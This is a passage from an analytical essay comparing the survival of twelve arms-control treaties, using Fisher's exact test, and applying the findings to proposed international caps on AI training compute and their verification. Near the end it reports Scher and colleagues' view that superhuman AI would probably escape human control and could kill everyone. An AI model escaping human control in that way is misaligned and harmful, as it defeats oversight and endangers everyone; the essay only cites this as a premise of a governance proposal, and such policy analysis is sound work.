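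Outside powers were gaining ground in four of the collapses and two of the survivors. This is a plausible cause of collapse, because the United States cited North Korea's missiles when it left one treaty and China's when it left another. But the 1963 test ban survived the Chinese and French tests. It still let the United States and the Soviet Union build weapons to deter China. Outsiders probably matter most when a restraint forbids the weapon a member wants to use against them.

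### Numerical limits and the gain from leaving

Of the seven features, numerical limits show the widest gap between survivors and failures. This agrees with Lippert's result that caps on great powers' forces have a poor record, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both samples include the naval, missile and conventional forces treaties.

The best counterexample, which is not in the table, is the 1974 treaty that caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It sets a numerical limit on two rivals and has been in force since 1990. But it limits the size of each explosion, not the number of weapons either side may own, so it does less to keep the balance between them fixed. It has also required almost no restraint from its members since they stopped testing in the 1990s.

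The number of members, rather than numerical limits, may explain why some restraints collapsed. Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for everyone, and a treaty between two countries ends if either leaves, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force when North Korea left. One country's exit could end five of the six collapsed restraints (all but the conventional forces treaty) and none of the survivors, so this feature separates the groups exactly as well as numerical limits do. Part of the difference may even be a matter of definition, since a treaty with 190 members can lose one and still count as a survivor, while a treaty with two can't.

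The more convincing explanation is that countries had little to gain by leaving the restraints that lasted. Individual cases show why, since the countries kept most of what they wanted. An army has cheaper ways to injure people than blinding them with lasers, and a bomb in orbit is harder to control than one in a silo. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the 1963 test ban did little to slow the growth of nuclear arsenals.

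Four nuclear powers have voluntarily stopped producing plutonium and uranium for weapons. In an interview for *The Irreversibility Paradox*, the nuclear weapons expert Pavel Podvig likewise attributed this restraint to a lack of demand for more material, not to any agreement or verification.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the important exception, because it has lasted even though a bomb would be very valuable to some of its members. The reasons might include protection by nuclear-armed allies, the cost of a weapons programme, the risk of sanctions, and the threat of attacks like the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A restraint on something valuable can apparently last if other countries make leaving dangerous enough. The United States faced no such pressure when it left its missile treaties.

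New START is the exception among the failures, because it ended even though neither the United States nor Russia seemed in a hurry to exceed its limits. Russia offered to keep to them afterwards.

### What helps a restraint get signed

All twelve restraints took effect, so the table can't show which features helped governments agree to them. The histories of individual treaties give a little evidence on this.

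Allowing underground tests clearly helped the adoption of the 1963 test ban treaty, because American military leaders accepted the ban on that basis. The clause that set aside territorial claims also helped the adoption of the Antarctic Treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term reassured countries that were unwilling in 1968 to give up nuclear weapons for ever. Without such terms, the countries concerned would not have had much reason to sign, but it is harder to say whether the terms still mattered thirty years later.

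Withdrawal clauses are more disputed. *The Irreversibility Paradox* argues that flexible agreements last longer, because governments accept a commitment more readily when they can leave it. The claim about acceptance is well supported, since the US Senate insisted on a right to leave the 1963 test ban. The claim that flexible agreements last longer is doubtful. The paper itself points out that the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the missile treaty and New START all have the same "extraordinary events" clause. Three of these survived and two collapsed. Of the paper's six cases, only the Biological Weapons Convention was still working fairly well in 2023. The Antarctic Treaty is both the oldest of the survivors and the hardest of them to leave.

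Governments have signed many numerical limits, perhaps because negotiators can bargain over a number and each side can show its parliament what the other gave up. But these limits seem to weaken later, when the balance they fixed has changed.

Governments are probably more likely to agree to a restraint, and to keep it, when they would gain little by leaving. A government that doesn't want a weapon will readily promise not to build it and has little reason to break the promise. In all the rejected proposals to limit nuclear weapons (the Baruch Plan, the standstill on hydrogen bombs and the limits on multiple warheads), at least one side expected a large advantage from going ahead.

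### How much can twelve cases show?

Suppose six of the twelve restraints share a feature that has nothing to do with survival. There are 924 ways to choose which six. In 36 of them, five of the restraints with the feature are survivors and one is a collapse, and in one more, all six are survivors. Including the equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 74 out of 924, a probability of 0.08. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test.

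Five survivors and one collapse had a low gain from leaving. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, which falls short of the usual research threshold of one in twenty. Numerical limits meet that threshold, with a p-value of 0.015. The p-values for the other five features are above 0.5.

Testing seven features makes it more likely that at least one will appear to matter by chance. If seven features unrelated to each other each occurred in half of the cases, and none affected survival, there would be a 44% chance that at least one showed a gap of five to one or more. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests is a simple correction, and it raises the p-value for numerical limits to about 0.11.

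Real effects can also go undetected in a sample this small. If 80% of all survivors and 40% of all collapses had some feature, comparing six survivors with six collapses would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 8% of the time. The similar counts for inspections are therefore weak evidence that inspections don't matter, but better evidence against the strong claim that survivors have inspections and failures lack them.

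Changing a single coding can move the results a long way.

| Feature | Change | Survivors | Collapses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | None | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.015 |
| Numerical limits | Treat the missile treaty as a ban | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.06 |
| Numerical limits | Also add the 150-kiloton cap | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.10 |
| Large gain from leaving | None | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.08 |
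| Large gain from leaving | Code the Biological Weapons Convention as "yes" | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Large gain from leaving | Code New START as "yes" instead | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.015 |

All of these changes are defensible. Lippert counts the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a cap, but others would call it a ban because it set the limit at zero. The Soviet Union evidently thought biological weapons were worth having, though the United States, which obeyed the convention, did not. Some American officials wanted to deploy more warheads to deter Russia and China together, so leaving New START may have been worth more than it seemed.

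How much a country would gain by leaving is the hardest feature to rate fairly. Anyone who knows that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty will tend to conclude that it had a lot to gain. In 1972, when the treaty was signed, a rater would probably have concluded the opposite, since neither superpower could build a defence that worked against a large attack. A fair test would need people to rate each restraint from documents written years before its outcome, without knowing which treaty they were reading about. Hiding the treaty's identity may be impossible for cases this famous.

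The cases also affect one another. Four of the six collapsed treaties were between the United States or its allies and Russia, and all four ended between 2002 and 2026, mostly as relations worsened. If those four count as one case, two of three collapses had numerical limits, compared with none of six survivors, and the p-value rises to 0.08. The survivors are related too, because the United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of five of them. Grouping those five as well leaves five cases and raises the p-value to 0.40.

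The comparison also depends on how success is defined. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost 30 years, and the missile and conventional forces treaties each lasted about 31. All three lasted longer than the blinding laser protocol has so far, at 28 years. If success means lasting at least 25 years, these three treaties count as successes. Numerical limits then appear in three of nine durable restraints and two of three short-lived ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.52). Numerical limits may be more closely related to whether a restraint has ended by now than to how long it lasted.

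### Which features would a limit on AI training have?

Scher and colleagues propose to ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a threshold some AI models had already passed in 2025. Finke assumes a similar cap in an agreement between China and NATO members but does not choose a number.

| Feature | Scher and colleagues' draft | Finke's outline |
|---|---|---|
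| On-site inspections | Yes, with continuing access to large groups of chips | Left to other work |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed end date | No | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Legal alternative | Existing models, smaller training runs and specialised AI | Existing models, smaller runs, better data and better algorithms |
| Numerical limits on rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Large gain from leaving | Probably | Probably |
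| Outsiders gaining | The draft tries to prevent it, by force if necessary | Finke plans for it as a pessimistic case |

Both proposals resemble the failed restraints in the two features that most separate survivors from failures. They would set a numerical limit on rivals, and a country that broke it might gain a great deal. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Finke also assumes that signatories can't switch off each other's computers, so their main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging their reputations.

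The proposed cap applies to each training run, not to the total computing power a country may own. In that respect, it is closer to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which has survived, than to the limits on navies' total tonnage. The cap would also be the same for everyone, unlike the naval ratios that Japan resented.

An equal cap favours whichever side is behind, so the leader has a reason to refuse it. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up that lead under their agreement. The United States rejected or avoided several nuclear proposals when it was ahead. This is mainly an obstacle to signing, but the problem could return afterwards if one side found another way to pull ahead.

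A fixed limit on computing would also restrain AI less every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match one that would have needed 243 times as many at the start. Their draft would restrict research into better algorithms to prevent this. Finke would not restrict such research and accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap. Scher and colleagues' approach would require much more of governments, while Finke's would give them a legal way to keep improving AI that might eventually make the limit pointless.

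A country could also leave an AI agreement quickly. A country that left the naval treaties needed years to build a battleship, so its rivals had time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves AI chips in existence, which would let a country that broke the agreement move fast, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

Researchers disagree about how well inspectors could verify a limit on AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's view that, with some preparation, the difficulties would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. It also notes that AI chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm, and that no comparable method shows in advance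 whether an AI system will cause harm. A cap on computing avoids some of this problem because inspectors would check how much training took place rather than predict what the system might do.

Other problems would remain. Hatz reports the concern that someone could release a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, a risk with no direct nuclear equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make checking compliance much harder. Solving these problems might persuade governments to sign an agreement, but the twelve cases offer little reason to expect that it would also keep them from leaving.

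Old arms treaties may be the wrong comparison for AI, because the twelve restraints mostly concern weapons and military activities, whereas AI is already a commercial product. Maas lists several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own, including a long and uncertain path to a finished technology with nothing profitable on the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds them absent or weaker for AI. Restraint therefore looks harder for AI than it does in the table, since companies as well as armies would lose something.

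The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging commercial comparison. It set numerical limits on profitable chemicals and has lasted since 1989. But manufacturers found substitutes that did the same job, and a country that cheated gained a little money, not an advantage over a military rival. Whether a limit on AI training would resemble the Protocol depends on how well smaller and specialised systems could replace the banned ones.

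Scher and colleagues believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape human control and could kill everyone, including the people who built it. If governments shared that belief, they would have nothing to gain by leaving the agreement, which would then look more like the restraints that survived. This is the most serious objection to the comparison, because none of the twelve restraints covered something that its owner expected to be fatal merely to build. But Scher and colleagues also say that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

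Such a belief could also fade during the agreement. If researchers used the pause to make advanced AI safer, as both proposals intend, each government would have less to fear from building it and more to gain from building it first. Finke's plan to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit would partly address this by giving governments a shared way to move forward before one of them decided to go alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require the United States and China to agree on any change to the limits, so either could keep them in place after the other had stopped believing in the danger.
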